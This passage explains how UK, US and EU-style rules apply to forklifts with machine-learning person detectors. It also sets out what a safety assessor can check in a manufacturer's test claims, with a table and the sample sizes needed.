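Great Britain's Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 keep the older EU rules, which have no category for machine learning. Their list of higher-risk products includes devices that detect people, so a detector sold separately may still need an outside assessor. Britain still accepts the CE mark on machinery, so many manufacturers will probably build one truck model to the newer EU rules and sell it in both markets.

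The United States has no general system of government approval for machinery before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration mainly regulates employers, who have to provide a safe workplace. Its forklift rule refers to an industry design standard and bars customers from making changes that affect safe operation without the manufacturer's written approval. The national robot standard, R15.06, adopts ISO 10218 and is voluntary. American manufacturers can be sued if a defective machine hurts someone, which gives them a reason to test well. But buyers have to ask for the test evidence themselves, and courts examine it only after an accident.

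### What an assessor can check

A notified body usually receives a file and a truck, and has a limited budget for checking the manufacturer's claims. Some of those claims are much easier to check than others.

| Claim in the file | What an assessor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Test images are separate from training images | Compare the lists of recordings, sites and workers | Whether developers tuned the model after seeing earlier test results |
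| The labels are accurate | Have other people relabel a random sample | People whom both groups overlook |
| The model missed nobody in 3,000 encounters | Recount them, watch a sample and repeat some with the truck | Whether the manufacturer left out an earlier, failed test |
| The sites represent customers' warehouses | Ask how the manufacturer chose them | What future customers' warehouses will be like |
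| The camera and scanner fail independently | Trace shared parts and cover both sensors with dust | Shared causes that nobody listed |

Relabelling 300 random frames would take a few hours, and finding no mistakes would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong. Staging 300 encounters without a miss would give the same limit for the miss rate, but only in the hall where the assessor staged them. That limit would be far too weak to support performance level d.

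An assessor can disprove a claim with much less effort. Suppose the manufacturer claims a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and the assessor stages 25 ordinary encounters that the developers have never seen, all within the stated operating conditions. A detector as good as claimed has about a 2.5% chance of missing anyone in those encounters, so a single miss would be a strong reason to withhold the certificate. The regulation allows such tests and lets the notified body ask for more specimens, but it does not set the number of scenes.

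Buyers may never learn how thorough the assessment was. The notified body writes an evaluation report on what it did and found, but it can release the contents only with the manufacturer's agreement, except as its duties to the authorities that supervise it require. A warehouse owner who wants to know how many encounters the assessor staged, and in how many buildings, should ask for that report before buying the trucks.
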